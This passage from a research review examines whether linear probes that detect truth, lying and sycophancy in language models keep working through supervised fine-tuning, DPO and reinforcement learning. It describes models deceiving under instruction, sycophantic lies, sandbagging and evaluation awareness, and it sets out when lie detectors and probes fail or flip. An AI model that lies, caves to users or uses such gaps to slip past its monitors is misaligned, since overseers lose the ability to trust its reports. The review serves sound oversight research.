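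### Where in the prompt the probe reads

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) more directly separated recognising a property from responding to it. It used a property unrelated to truth, whether a human or an AI wrote a given German text, and covered six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The texts were students' chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries, each with AI-written counterparts. Laubrock fitted probes on one version of each model and applied them to the other, both at the tokens of the text and at the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer.

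The paper measures separation by d′, roughly the distance between the two classes in standard deviations. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and a d′ of 2 to 0.92.

At the text tokens, moving a probe between checkpoints lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. Many of those probes were at the highest d′ the test could register, which would hide small losses. On the chat messages, where probes scored below that maximum, the largest loss was 0.16. At the last token, the loss grew with depth and averaged between 0.7 and 1.9 in the top third of the layers. Refit probes still worked there, but in four of the six models they did worse after post-training on at least one set of texts. Training had apparently rotated the feature at the last token and, in some models, weakened it.

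Laubrock tested the transfer of truth probes only at the last token. In the upper layers, probes for truth and for fake hotel reviews lost between 0.5 and 1.1, except OLMo 2's probe for negated statements, which lost nothing.

This seems to conflict with the results of Du and colleagues, who also read the last token and found almost no loss. The most likely explanation is that they read layer 12 of 32, well below the layers where Laubrock's probes transferred worst. It is also unclear which token they read. In the main text they describe the last token of a prompt with four examples, which would be the answer position, but in the appendix they say they learned the direction from the last token of each bare statement, which would be a text token. Whichever token they used, both sets of results can be right, but neither study tested a truth probe at both positions and at every depth.

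Jayabahu's secret-bit experiments show that probing for truth at the answer position is risky, because the probe's score there followed the answer the model was about to give. In a Llama-3.1-8B trained to lie to a rival, the probe ranked every case backwards. The same happened in models that were only told to lie, if they lied on every trial.

### Truth or association?

Training also affects the text tokens. Laubrock also fitted probes on affirmative public statements and tested them, within the same checkpoint, on negated ones such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, two fully open models, the probes did worse than chance, with AUROCs equivalent to 0.18 and 0.16. After supervised fine-tuning, probes fitted the same way scored 0.69 and 0.98. In the base models, the direction apparently tracked whether the city and the country belong together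 and ignored the word "not".

This matters for the main result because none of the six sets in the probe test by Du and colleagues consists of negated statements. A statement like "The city of Paris is in France" is true exactly when the city and country match, so a base direction that tracked only matching pairs could have passed all of their tests.

Their choice of layer makes this plausible. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between layers 4 and 10, probes fitted on affirmative statements ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, but by the middle layers they ranked them correctly. At layer 12, during this transition, a direction that reverses under negation and one that doesn't each explained about a third of the truth-related variation.

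Instruction tuning may have less effect on how well probes generalize to negated statements in Llama than in OLMo 2 or Apertus. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements in the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and in each version the probes generalized to negated statements on four of six topics. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so the AUROC could have changed considerably without changing the count.

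In OLMo 2, fine-tuning changed how the model represents the statement itself. Laubrock ran the base model on negated statements and replaced its activations at the statement's tokens with those of the fine-tuned version. At layer 12, this replacement alone produced 82% of the improvement in true-or-false answers that came from fine-tuning. The effect persisted when the statement came before the question, so it did not depend on the model having already seen the task. In Apertus, the same replacement produced at most 23% of the improvement, and most of the improvement came from the tokens after the statement.

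### Larger models, reasoning and harder claims

Evidence from larger models is less direct. Bao and colleagues found that probes generalised to negated statements on five of six topics in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in the instruct version. Because they fitted a new probe to each checkpoint, the result shows that probes could still detect truth after tuning, but it doesn't show whether the direction stayed the same.

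Laubrock fitted truth probes to statements of diverse facts in six models, before and after post-training. The largest drop in AUROC was small, from 0.91 to 0.88, in OLMo 3 7B Think, which its developers trained to reason at length before answering. The other five models stayed between 0.90 and 0.95.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a probe that was fitted before reinforcement learning and left unchanged afterwards. They used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that judged whether a conclusion followed from given rules. Some of their reward settings taught the model to call almost everything derivable. In ten such models, the probe still mostly ranked derivable cases above underivable ones, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. Its scores had shifted, though, so at the original cut-off it labelled 55–98% of the underivable cases as derivable. The task depends on rules in the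 prompt rather than remembered facts, so it extends the evidence to a different kind of truth.

The truth direction may be less stable for claims that take several steps to check than for simple facts. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became separable much later in the network for arithmetic and for statements that require counting several cities. A monitor for such claims would have to read deeper layers, where Laubrock's probes lost the most at the answer position.

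Accuracy is also a poor guide to alarm rates at a fixed threshold. In Shire and Kim's probes for harmful prompts, the old threshold missed its target even though refitting the probe changed its AUROC by a median of at most 0.01.

Finally, researchers wrote most of the statements in these tests, and the model only processed them. A lie detector has to work on what the model itself asserts, including when it agrees with a user's mistake. Ying and colleagues found that post-training made truth probes generalise less well in that setting.

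## Do the features for lying and sycophancy survive as well?

Features for lying and sycophancy are still readable after post-training, but the feature for sycophancy seems to become less closely related to the one for factual truth. In a chat model, a probe trained on true and false statements is worse at detecting answers changed to agree with a user than the same kind of probe is in the base model. It is less clear whether training moved the feature, because base and chat models give different answers, and lie detectors often fail on a new kind of lie even when the weights stay the same.

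### Sycophantic lying in base and chat models

The main evidence comes from Ying and colleagues, who assembled true and false statements of five kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. They also built a set of sycophantic lies from the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. They asked the model each question on its own and treated its answer as its belief. Then they asked again, adding the biography of a highly qualified user who named a preferred answer.

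Suppose the model picks A on its own. If the user prefers D and the model switches to D, the answer counts as a lie. In the matching honest case, the same user asks the same question but prefers A, and the model picks A.

In another set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and a true or false statement follows. Ying and colleagues counted the true statements as the lies because the user expects a falsehood.

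In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on the expectation-inverted set. A probe trained on the inverted set scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance. However, the inverted set is weak evidence about lying, because a model that states a truth while playing a dishonest person has not asserted anything it treats as false.

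Ying and colleagues compared base and chat models only on sycophancy. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth (all but ethical) detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama. The AUROC was 0.62 in the larger chat model and 0.59 in the smaller one. If probe scores are roughly normal, the gap between the average scores of sycophantic and honest answers fell from 0.91 standard deviations in the base models to 0.43 and 0.32 in the chat models, a drop of between half and two-thirds.

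A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern. Truth and sycophancy probes also had more similar directions in the base models, which fits the close link between how well a probe transfers and the Mahalanobis cosine. In two Qwen-2.5 models, however, the drop appeared only when Ying and colleagues fitted the probes with stronger regularisation. This penalty on large weights affects a probe's direction, so the result depends partly on how one fits the probe.

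Ying and colleagues fitted and tested each probe within a single checkpoint, rather than freezing it and testing it on another, so the truth direction, the sycophancy direction, or both may have moved. The results do rule out erasure, because in the 70-billion-parameter chat model, a probe trained on sycophantic lies scored above 0.95 on held-out examples of them. A probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each one as the best specialised probe.

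It is less clear what the sycophancy probe detects. The user's preferred answer conflicts with the answer the model gave on its own in every lie and matches it in every honest case. A probe could reach 0.95 by detecting this conflict, without detecting anything about the model's own assertion.

### Does the change explain sycophancy in chat models?

Ying and colleagues suggest that the change in geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Their evidence is a correlation across a few pairs of checkpoints, and they did not test whether moving the features back together reduces sycophancy. Transfer was already weak in the base models.

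It is also doubtful that chat models are more sycophantic in the relevant way. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) measures how often a model abandons a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt points to a wrong one, which it calls caving. In chat format, four of six tuned models caved more than their base models. But four of the six base models rarely answered correctly in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. When both versions were given plain text, tuning reduced caving in four of the six models and raised it in one, from 33% to 43%.

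Other kinds of sycophancy do increase. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families and found that agreement with users' opinions rose from 71–72% in the base models to 92–94% in the final ones. But when users disputed a correct answer, the final models gave it up less often than the base models (43–68% of the time, down from 59–78%).

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite for such disputes. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every post-trained checkpoint did. The results may conflict because the objections in Yang and colleagues' test escalated to arguments and citations. The same paper found that every base model already deferred to a claim in the prompt. This is closer to Ying and colleagues' test, in which the user names an answer along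 with the question.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested far more models, with 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They wrote the model's first verdict on a short moral story themselves, then had the user disagree. In most lineages, the model already yielded to the user before post-training. The rate of yielding changed by a median of 11 percentage points from base to final model, rising in some lineages and falling in others. If base models already yield this much, a change that comes with post-training cannot be the main cause of the yielding.

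Gupta and colleagues also found that in three of five models, eight attention heads (components that move information between tokens) accounted for most of the effect. Resetting these heads' outputs to their values without the hint reversed 69–92% of caving. Copying the base model's weights for such heads into the tuned model barely changed its caving, so post-training had not created the behaviour by changing those heads.

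The heads still depend on input from earlier layers, so a change in representation could matter. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues computed the average difference between the activations of a fine-tuned model and its base model at one layer, and added it to the base model. The base model then followed the hint on 87% of test items, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model. A random direction had no such effect. Their direction had no known connection to truth, but the same method could test Ying and colleagues' explanation by shifting a chat model's sycophancy feature back towards its truth direction and checking whether the model caves less.

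Another, simpler explanation for the poor transfer is that some changed answers are not lies. The users in Ying and colleagues' prompts have doctorates and senior posts, so a model may accept their word and treat the new answer as true. A truth probe would then be right not to flag it. If this happens more often in chat models than in base models, transfer would fall even if no feature had moved. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had first answered confidently, or only those it had first answered correctly. That makes uncertainty alone a less likely explanation, but a user can also persuade a model to change a confident answer.

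The two checkpoints probably also lied about different questions. Huang and Cai tried to predict which stories would sway each of six released models. Once they had accounted for the base model's answers without pressure, adding its answers under pressure reduced the remaining prediction error by at most 15%. Ying and colleagues do not specify whether each base model processed its own changed answers or the chat model's. If it processed its own, the test questions would differ between checkpoints. If it processed the chat model's, it would be reading lies it might not have produced.

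### A prompt can flip the truth direction without any training

A larger confound is that truth representations can reverse when the prompt asks for lies, even though the model's weights stay the same. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told Llama-2-70b-chat either to be honest or to lie, then asked it whether easy statements were true. They fitted truth probes to the outputs of single attention heads at the last token of the prompt. Up to the early-middle layers, some probes fitted under the honest instruction were still about 90% accurate under the lying one. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many fell to as little as 10%, and the probes fitted under the two instructions pointed in opposite directions.

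Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates the result. To test where this happens, they copied the outputs of 46 attention heads in layers 19 to 23 from the honest run into the lying run. Accuracy on scientific facts rose from 4% to 83%. But the later probes may have been detecting the answer the model was about to give rather than whether the statement was true, as in Jayabahu's secret-bit experiments.

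In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) examined the change in finer detail using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many learned features, or latents, of which only a few are active at once. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average latents under truthful and neutral instructions were similar, with a cosine above 0.95 at every layer. The average latents under deceptive instructions diverged sharply from these between layers 10 and 16. Part of this shift may reflect the instruction's wording, since only the deceptive prompt called the model "dishonest".

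Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the three instructions, on the answer that the instruction called for. The probes predicted the model's answer under all three, but this does not show that a truth probe still works when the instruction changes.

In their behavioural tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged only 10% of simple affirmative statements correctly when told to deceive, while a Mistral-7B model still judged 92% correctly. Post-training changes how readily a model follows instructions, so the same deceptive prompt may produce lies in a chat model and honest answers in its base model. A probe's score could then differ between the two checkpoints because the behaviour changed, even if every feature stayed the same.

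### Detectors often learn one kind of lie

If a detector fails on a later checkpoint, the lies themselves may have changed. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples of models' own answers in 12 settings. The settings included sycophancy, false statements under pressure, and sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 models with LoRA to say whether an answer was a lie, training on half the kinds of lie and testing on the rest.

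Fine-tuning raised the detectors' AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies used in training, but it reached only about 0.70–0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking the model. Training on more varied lies did not help. A detector trained on denials of one ability transferred to another kind of sandbagging that also involved claimed inability, which suggests it had learned the surface form of such claims. These detectors answer a question in words, so the result does not directly apply to probes.

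Probes for lying and deception also do worse on data that differ from their training data. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on each of six datasets in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The average AUROC was 0.983 on the training dataset and 0.732 on the other five, and 6 of the 30 transfers between datasets were worse than chance. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on instructed deception did worse on spontaneous deception than probes trained on spontaneous examples.

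Sycophancy also divides into kinds, more sharply in some models than in others. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. Training a probe on one and testing it on the other lowered AUROC by 0.06–0.07 in Gemma-3-12B-IT and by 0.22–0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) found that five sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, and that probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them.

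A model may have a shared feature even if probes transfer poorly. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports that restricting probes to a few well-chosen directions of variation let them transfer to new deception datasets almost as well as probes trained on those datasets. An ordinary probe may have favoured features peculiar to its training set. Post-training could make this more or less likely, and the difference would appear as a change in the geometry of truth in a comparison like Ying and colleagues'.

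Label noise adds to the problem. When Hopkins and colleagues had another model check their labels, about a quarter changed. Labels based only on whether an answer changed were especially poor for sycophancy, because adding a hint sometimes changed the answer at random, including away from the user's view. Ying and colleagues also relied on changed answers, though they filtered theirs. If one checkpoint's answers are less stable than the other's, labelling by changed answers will put more accidental "lies" in the less stable checkpoint's test set.

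### Following a detector through training

A few studies come closer to testing survival directly. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) measured how much deception a probe missed in preference-trained Llama models. The main results used the original probe on the original model's activations. A check using a new probe, fitted and tested on the trained model's activations, found the same share of undetected deception within error.

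Preference training had therefore not made deception harder to detect with a refit probe. The check did not apply the old probe to the new activations, so it could not have shown whether the deception direction had rotated. It also provides little evidence about lies a model tells unprompted, because the detector separated instructed deception from truthful answers almost perfectly but barely picked up spontaneous deception.

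Al Zami and colleagues applied a detector from an earlier checkpoint to a later one, although the training in between was a narrow fine-tune. The fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has information about the user's gender but denies having it. The detector is the sum of two directions in the model's activations. The first is the difference between activations when the model plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. The second separates questions the model can answer from questions nobody can answer, where each question is followed by the same scripted denial.

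The detector built on the original model scored 0.802 when applied unchanged to the fine-tuned model, and 0.841 when rebuilt inside the fine-tuned model. The small gap doesn't show that the feature survived, because 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.824 on the same data, which puts the unchanged detector's score within the range of chance.

There is some evidence that a sycophancy direction from pre-training still works after post-training. Huang and Cai describe a study in which Moskvoretskii and colleagues took directions for character traits, including sycophancy, from early in pre-training and could still use them to steer the post-trained models. As with other steering results, the direction that steers the model may not be the one that a probe for sycophantic lies would find.

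A fair test would run both checkpoints on both sets of transcripts. If each checkpoint processes only its own lies, a drop in the score may come from differences in the lies rather than in the activations. Al Zami and colleagues did part of this by running the original model on the fine-tuned model's transcripts. The direction for known and unknown answers, built inside the fine-tuned model, scored 0.861 in that model, while the original model's activations on the same text gave 0.629. Because the text was identical, the gap points to a difference in the models' internal states.

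The labels also have to mean the same thing in both checkpoints. For sycophancy, the questions should be ones that both models answer consistently and in the same way when no user states a view, and on which both then give in to the same user. There may be few such questions, since Ying and colleagues found a sycophancy rate of 8.5% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. If two checkpoints each gave in at that rate independently, both would give in on only 0.7% of questions. The honest examples should include cases where the user is wrong and the model resists, so that a probe cannot succeed just by detecting disagreement.

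Besides applying the usual controls, researchers should keep the kind of lie fixed. Token position matters in particular because *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* found little sign of spontaneous deception at the last token of the prompt, before the response began. Researchers could then compare a frozen deception probe with a refit one, and run a frozen probe for factual truth on the same checkpoints. If the deception probe lost accuracy and the factual one did not, that would be good evidence that training had changed something specific to deception.

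## Which stage of post-training changes these features most?

Supervised fine-tuning appears to change these features most. Later preference training and reinforcement learning seem to leave the features' directions almost unchanged, but they continue to change how strongly the model's answers depend on them. The evidence on honesty is thin because only a few of the stage-by-stage measurements concern truth, and none tracks a lie detector through every stage.

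### What the released checkpoints can separate

Many companies release only a base model and a finished one. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes the intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 models, and for Tülu 3, its post-training recipe for Meta's Llama models. In all three, SFT comes first, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Researchers can run the same probe on each checkpoint and see which stage changes the result.

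If a feature changes between two post-training stages, we cannot conclude that the training objective caused the change, because the stages also differ in data, length and starting point. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes these differences for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. The "Think" version goes through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, then DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs. The "Instruct" version starts from the Think version's SFT checkpoint and goes through SFT on about 2.2 million more examples without reasoning traces, so its own SFT checkpoint reflects two rounds of SFT on very different data.

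The order of the stages also matters. DPO always starts from a model that SFT has already changed, so DPO may have a small effect only because SFT already made the change DPO would have made to a base model. Two rounds of training with the same objective can also have opposite effects. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much OLMo-3's explanations of its own answers help someone predict its behaviour. The score rose over post-training as a whole, but the Instruct version's second round of SFT lowered it to below its value at the shared SFT checkpoint.

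### Truth at each stage

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how well a linear probe can detect truth at successive OLMo-3 checkpoints. They built pairs of statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts. "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, for instance, and its partner ends in "United States Marine Corps". The false ending is always true of someone else, which makes wording a poor guide. Their measure is probe error, defined as 1 − AUROC, so lower is better and 0.5 is chance. With a million labelled statements for training, the errors were:

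| Checkpoint | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pre-training | 0.286 (10,000 steps) | 0.177 (15,000 steps) |
| End of first pre-training stage | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of second pre-training stage | 0.105 | not measured |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| After SFT, after DPO and final model | about 0.096 (all within 0.002) | about 0.062 (all within 0.002) |

Most of the improvement came during pre-training. In the 7B model, post-training lowered the error by 0.015, less than a tenth of the drop between step 10,000 and the base release. All of that reduction came during SFT, and neither DPO nor reinforcement learning brought any measurable further improvement.

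The gain was larger when labels were scarce. With 1,000 labels, post-training lowered the error from 0.21 to 0.14–0.16 in the 7B model and from 0.15 to 0.10–0.11 in the 32B model. Post-training may therefore have done more to make the distinction easy for a probe to find than to increase what a well-trained probe can extract. With 1,000 labels, DPO did have a visible effect at 7B, lowering the error from 0.16 to 0.14, but it had no visible effect at 32B.

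Wu and Wei refitted the probe at every checkpoint, choosing the best of several layers each time, so their results do not show whether the truth direction stayed the same. Post-training also does not always lower the error. It did so at all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, by 13–40%, but two post-trained 27-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, had errors of 0.036 and 0.037, slightly above the 0.032 predicted from the trend in smaller Qwen3.5 base models.

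The changes were less smooth in a smaller experiment by Maruyama and Pace, described in an exploratory LessWrong post. They studied 39 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B and fitted a truth direction to statements about cities, always at layer 15. The AUROC rose gradually during pre-training, became unstable around the post-training checkpoints, and then returned to nearly 1. Measuring at a fixed layer may show disturbances that disappear when researchers choose the best layer at each checkpoint.

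### Other features that change at SFT

Three other features, none of them about honesty, show the same break between the base model and SFT.

One such feature is evaluation awareness, the difference between a model's activations when the prompt indicates a test and when it indicates ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) computed a mean-difference direction from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair suggesting a real user and the other an evaluator. For both sizes of OLMo-3, the directions from the SFT, DPO and Think checkpoints had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another (angles under 4 degrees). Their cosine with the base model's direction was only 0.72 at 7B and 0.83 at 32B (about 44 and 34 degrees). The direction also classified prompts much better after SFT than before, with little change in later stages.

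Because every checkpoint processed the same 16 pairs, a cosine of 0.998 means that the way activations differed on those prompts changed very little during DPO and reinforcement learning. But the activations as a whole may have barely changed, and Heidari and colleagues did not track unrelated directions for comparison, so the result does not show that training preserved this feature in particular.

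The second feature is the model's memory of something stated earlier in the prompt. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, wrote prompts that assign tasks to several entities, add distracting text and then ask for one entity's task. In the OLMo-2-7B base model, a probe recovered the right task 78.7% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 95.3% after SFT and then levelled off. The model's own errors also fell mostly at SFT, from 194 in 400 trials to 58, then to 49 after DPO and 48 in the final model.

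The third is harmfulness, the main subject of Maruyama and Pace's post. At each of the 39 checkpoints, they computed a direction from harmless to harmful prompts, both for harm in general and for seven kinds, such as violence and privacy violations. When they compared the directions across checkpoints by cosine similarity, they found three groups: early and middle pre-training, late pre-training including the base model, and the three post-trained checkpoints. Uneven gaps between checkpoints could explain some of these boundaries, but Maruyama and Pace consider the break between the base model and SFT too pronounced for that.

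The AUROCs in this experiment are much less informative than the cosines. Harmful and harmless prompts contain different words, so the AUROCs were already above 0.9 near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. When a language model rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, the early AUROCs dropped to about 0.6–0.8.

All seven kinds of harm followed nearly the same course, and the average activation for harmless prompts jumped at the same points. This suggests that SFT moves the activations as a whole, which fits Tsatsos's finding that unrelated control directions rotated about as much as the safety direction. If so, the truth direction probably rotates during SFT too. A probe trained before SFT may still work afterward, as the base model's truth probe did on the Tülu fine-tune that Du and colleagues tested.

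### What keeps changing after SFT

The directions may settle at SFT, but their effect on the model's answers keeps changing after it. The clearest example is *From Leniency to Suspicion*, in which AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) asked models whether social media posts were true while varying only the poster's job. They computed one direction for lower-status jobs and another for false claims. In the deep layers of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model, the cosine between the two was −0.24, so the lower-status direction pointed slightly away from the false-claim direction. This opposition was gone from SFT onwards.

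Steering along the status direction moved the base model's verdict towards "true" and the later checkpoints' verdicts towards "false". On the paper's scale, where 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points near even odds, the effect was −0.009 in the base model, +0.005 after SFT, +0.009 after DPO and +0.011 in the final model. SFT accounts for about 70% of the total change. That total is less than one percentage point, but AlDahoul and Zaki had fixed their main predictions in advance and confirmed them on 400 new claims. Probes for a poster's job were almost perfectly accurate at every stage, so they would not have revealed the change.

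In the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, where only the answers were measured, the added doubt about lower-status posters also grew at each stage, from 0.012 after SFT to 0.016 after DPO and 0.021 in the final model.

The direction for evaluation awareness was almost identical after SFT, DPO and Think training, but the effect of steering along it grew at each stage in the 7B model. In the 32B model, the effect was strongest in the base version, weaker after SFT and DPO, and stronger again in the Think version. The share of the 32B model's responses with at least a hint that the prompt might be a test rose from 0.9% in the base version to 3.4% after SFT, 3.8% after DPO and 6.1% in the Think version.

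DPO can increase or reduce sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* measured how often a model drops a correct answer when the user merely asks whether it is sure and disagrees. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint gave in most often and DPO reduced the rate. In OLMo-2, the rate kept rising through SFT, DPO and the final stage. The paper also describes work by Blank and colleagues in which this behaviour grew mainly at the preference stage. These results are measurements of answers, so they do not show whether an internal feature changed.

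The feature itself may form long before these changes in behaviour. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) followed directions for character traits, including sycophancy, through 17 pre-training checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. The directions appeared early and stayed stable.

### Objective, amount of training or chat format?

The simplest explanation for the large change at SFT is the amount of training. OLMo-3 7B Think was trained on more than eleven times as many SFT examples as preference pairs. The number of examples is only a rough guide to how far the weights move, but a gap this wide suggests that SFT would change the features more even if the two objectives were equally disruptive per example.

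Evidence from reinforcement learning without SFT supports the same conclusion. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed an OLMo-3 "RL-Zero" model, which goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, through 2,400 steps of training on code. The accuracy of a probe for in-context memory, frozen at the base model, fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a refit probe fell only to 0.792. Reinforcement learning can therefore move a feature considerably when it runs for long enough and no SFT comes first. This result comes from one training run and one feature, and in a related test with more items to remember, the refit probe showed no clear decline.

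The training objective alone explains little, since DPO had opposite effects on sycophancy in Tülu 3 and OLMo-2. The rest of the post-training recipe also matters. AlDahoul and Zaki found that Tülu 3's post-training made Llama-3.1 70B more suspicious of lower-status posters, while Meta's post-training of the same base model did not.

Chat format is harder to rule out as an explanation. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, OLMo-3 is already trained on instructions and reasoning traces before SFT, but without the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, so those tokens are among the things that are new at SFT. Wu and Wei put every statement in the same chat template, even for base models, so a difference in the input text cannot explain their result. But they took the activation at the template's last token, which comes after the statement. The probe may have improved at SFT partly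 because the model learned to carry information about the statement forward to that token.

Laubrock's results make this plausible, since probes moved between checkpoints lost far more performance at the last token of the prompt than at the tokens of the text. Heidari and colleagues also measured activations at the last token of a formatted prompt, so some of the 34-to-44-degree rotation they found could come from the format.

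Format does not explain every change at SFT. *Locating Sycophancy* ran each checkpoint with and without the chat template and found that the template neither created nor removed the sycophantic behaviour. AlDahoul and Zaki measured activations at the same closing word, "Answer:", at every stage and still found that the effect of job status reversed at SFT.

An experiment could separate the three explanations by training two copies of one base model, one by SFT on the preferred answers from a set of preference pairs and the other by DPO on the same pairs. Training would stop for each copy once its weights had moved the same distance from the base model's. Repeating this with plain text and with a chat template would isolate the effect of format. A truth probe at the last word of the statement, before any template tokens, would show which factor moved the feature. None of these studies controlled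 training this way.

### RLHF and long reinforcement learning

Very little of this evidence concerns RLHF, because OLMo and Tülu 3 use DPO for preference training. The finding that these features change little at that stage therefore comes from fairly short DPO runs after very large SFT runs. RLHF could affect honesty features differently, because it trains the model on its own answers, which change during training. Wu and Wei's large dataset of an assistant agreeing with true and false claims could help test this for sycophancy, but they used it only on base models.

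Long reinforcement learning is almost as poorly studied. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) gives one reason not to extrapolate from SFT and DPO. In Tülu-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks steadily reduced the number of directions over which the activations effectively spread, in sharp contrast to SFT and DPO. The measurement does not show which directions shrank or whether they included features for truth or deception.

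Bottman and Oblomkov's study of a small Qwen model is still the closest test of how truth features change under reinforcement learning. The old probe mostly kept its ranking, but its scores shifted. OLMo-3 offers a much longer run to study, because its 32B Think model was trained with further reinforcement learning to produce OLMo-3.1. Wu and Wei measured the earlier model but not OLMo-3.1.

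## What happens inside a model that is fine-tuned to say false things?

The effect depends on what the training rewards. A model that learns to give wrong answers only when a cue is present usually still represents the right ones, but a model trained on thousands of documents asserting a plausible falsehood tends to represent the falsehood as true. Fine-tuning of any kind also changes the activations, which can cause a probe to flag dishonesty where there is none.

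### Three possible outcomes

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to say that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The model may still represent 350°F as correct and say 450°F anyway, and a truth probe could then expose the lie. Or the model may come to represent 450°F as correct, and then a truth probe will not flag the claim.

Training may also add a new signal that marks the model's false-answering mode, regardless of what the model represents about cakes. A detector could use this signal, but the signal would not show whether the model still has the right answer. It can appear alongside either of the other outcomes.

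A researcher can find out what the model represents about cakes by fitting a truth probe on the fine-tuned model's activations for unrelated facts, then applying it to both temperatures. The researcher can test for a mode signal by checking whether a classifier can distinguish activations in the false-answering mode from those in the truthful mode.

### Models that err only on a cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make a systematic error when it named Bob. In the addition set, for example, the models learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high.

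They trained probes on the fine-tuned models' activations for Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. To measure how much of the truth the probes recovered, they used

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap.

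These probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, some of them tracked the model's wrong output instead of the truth, much as truth probes do when a model is prompted to lie. The correct answers could still be decoded from the last layer, where a probe trained on correct labels for Bob's prompts scored 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's.

The models' activations also indicated whether they were answering for Alice or for Bob. Mallen and colleagues fitted an anomaly detector only to the probe scores from Alice's easy questions. The detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. It did worst on the three question sets where the models behaved much the same for Bob as for Alice, which suggests that it was detecting more than the name.

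This design makes it more likely that the model still represents the truth internally, because half of the training rewarded correct answers. Some prompts also asked what Bob thinks ("Does Bob think that..."), so a model could give the "wrong" answer as an accurate report of Bob's opinion. How much of the model is retrained may matter too. When Mallen and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the best method's share on the harder test fell from 76% to 69%.

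Information that a model is trained to conceal can also remain readable in its activations. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. They recovered it with sparse autoencoders and with the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into word predictions, but methods that did not use the model's internals also worked. Withholding a word is different from asserting a falsehood, so this is only indirect evidence about lying.

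### Facts implanted with synthetic documents

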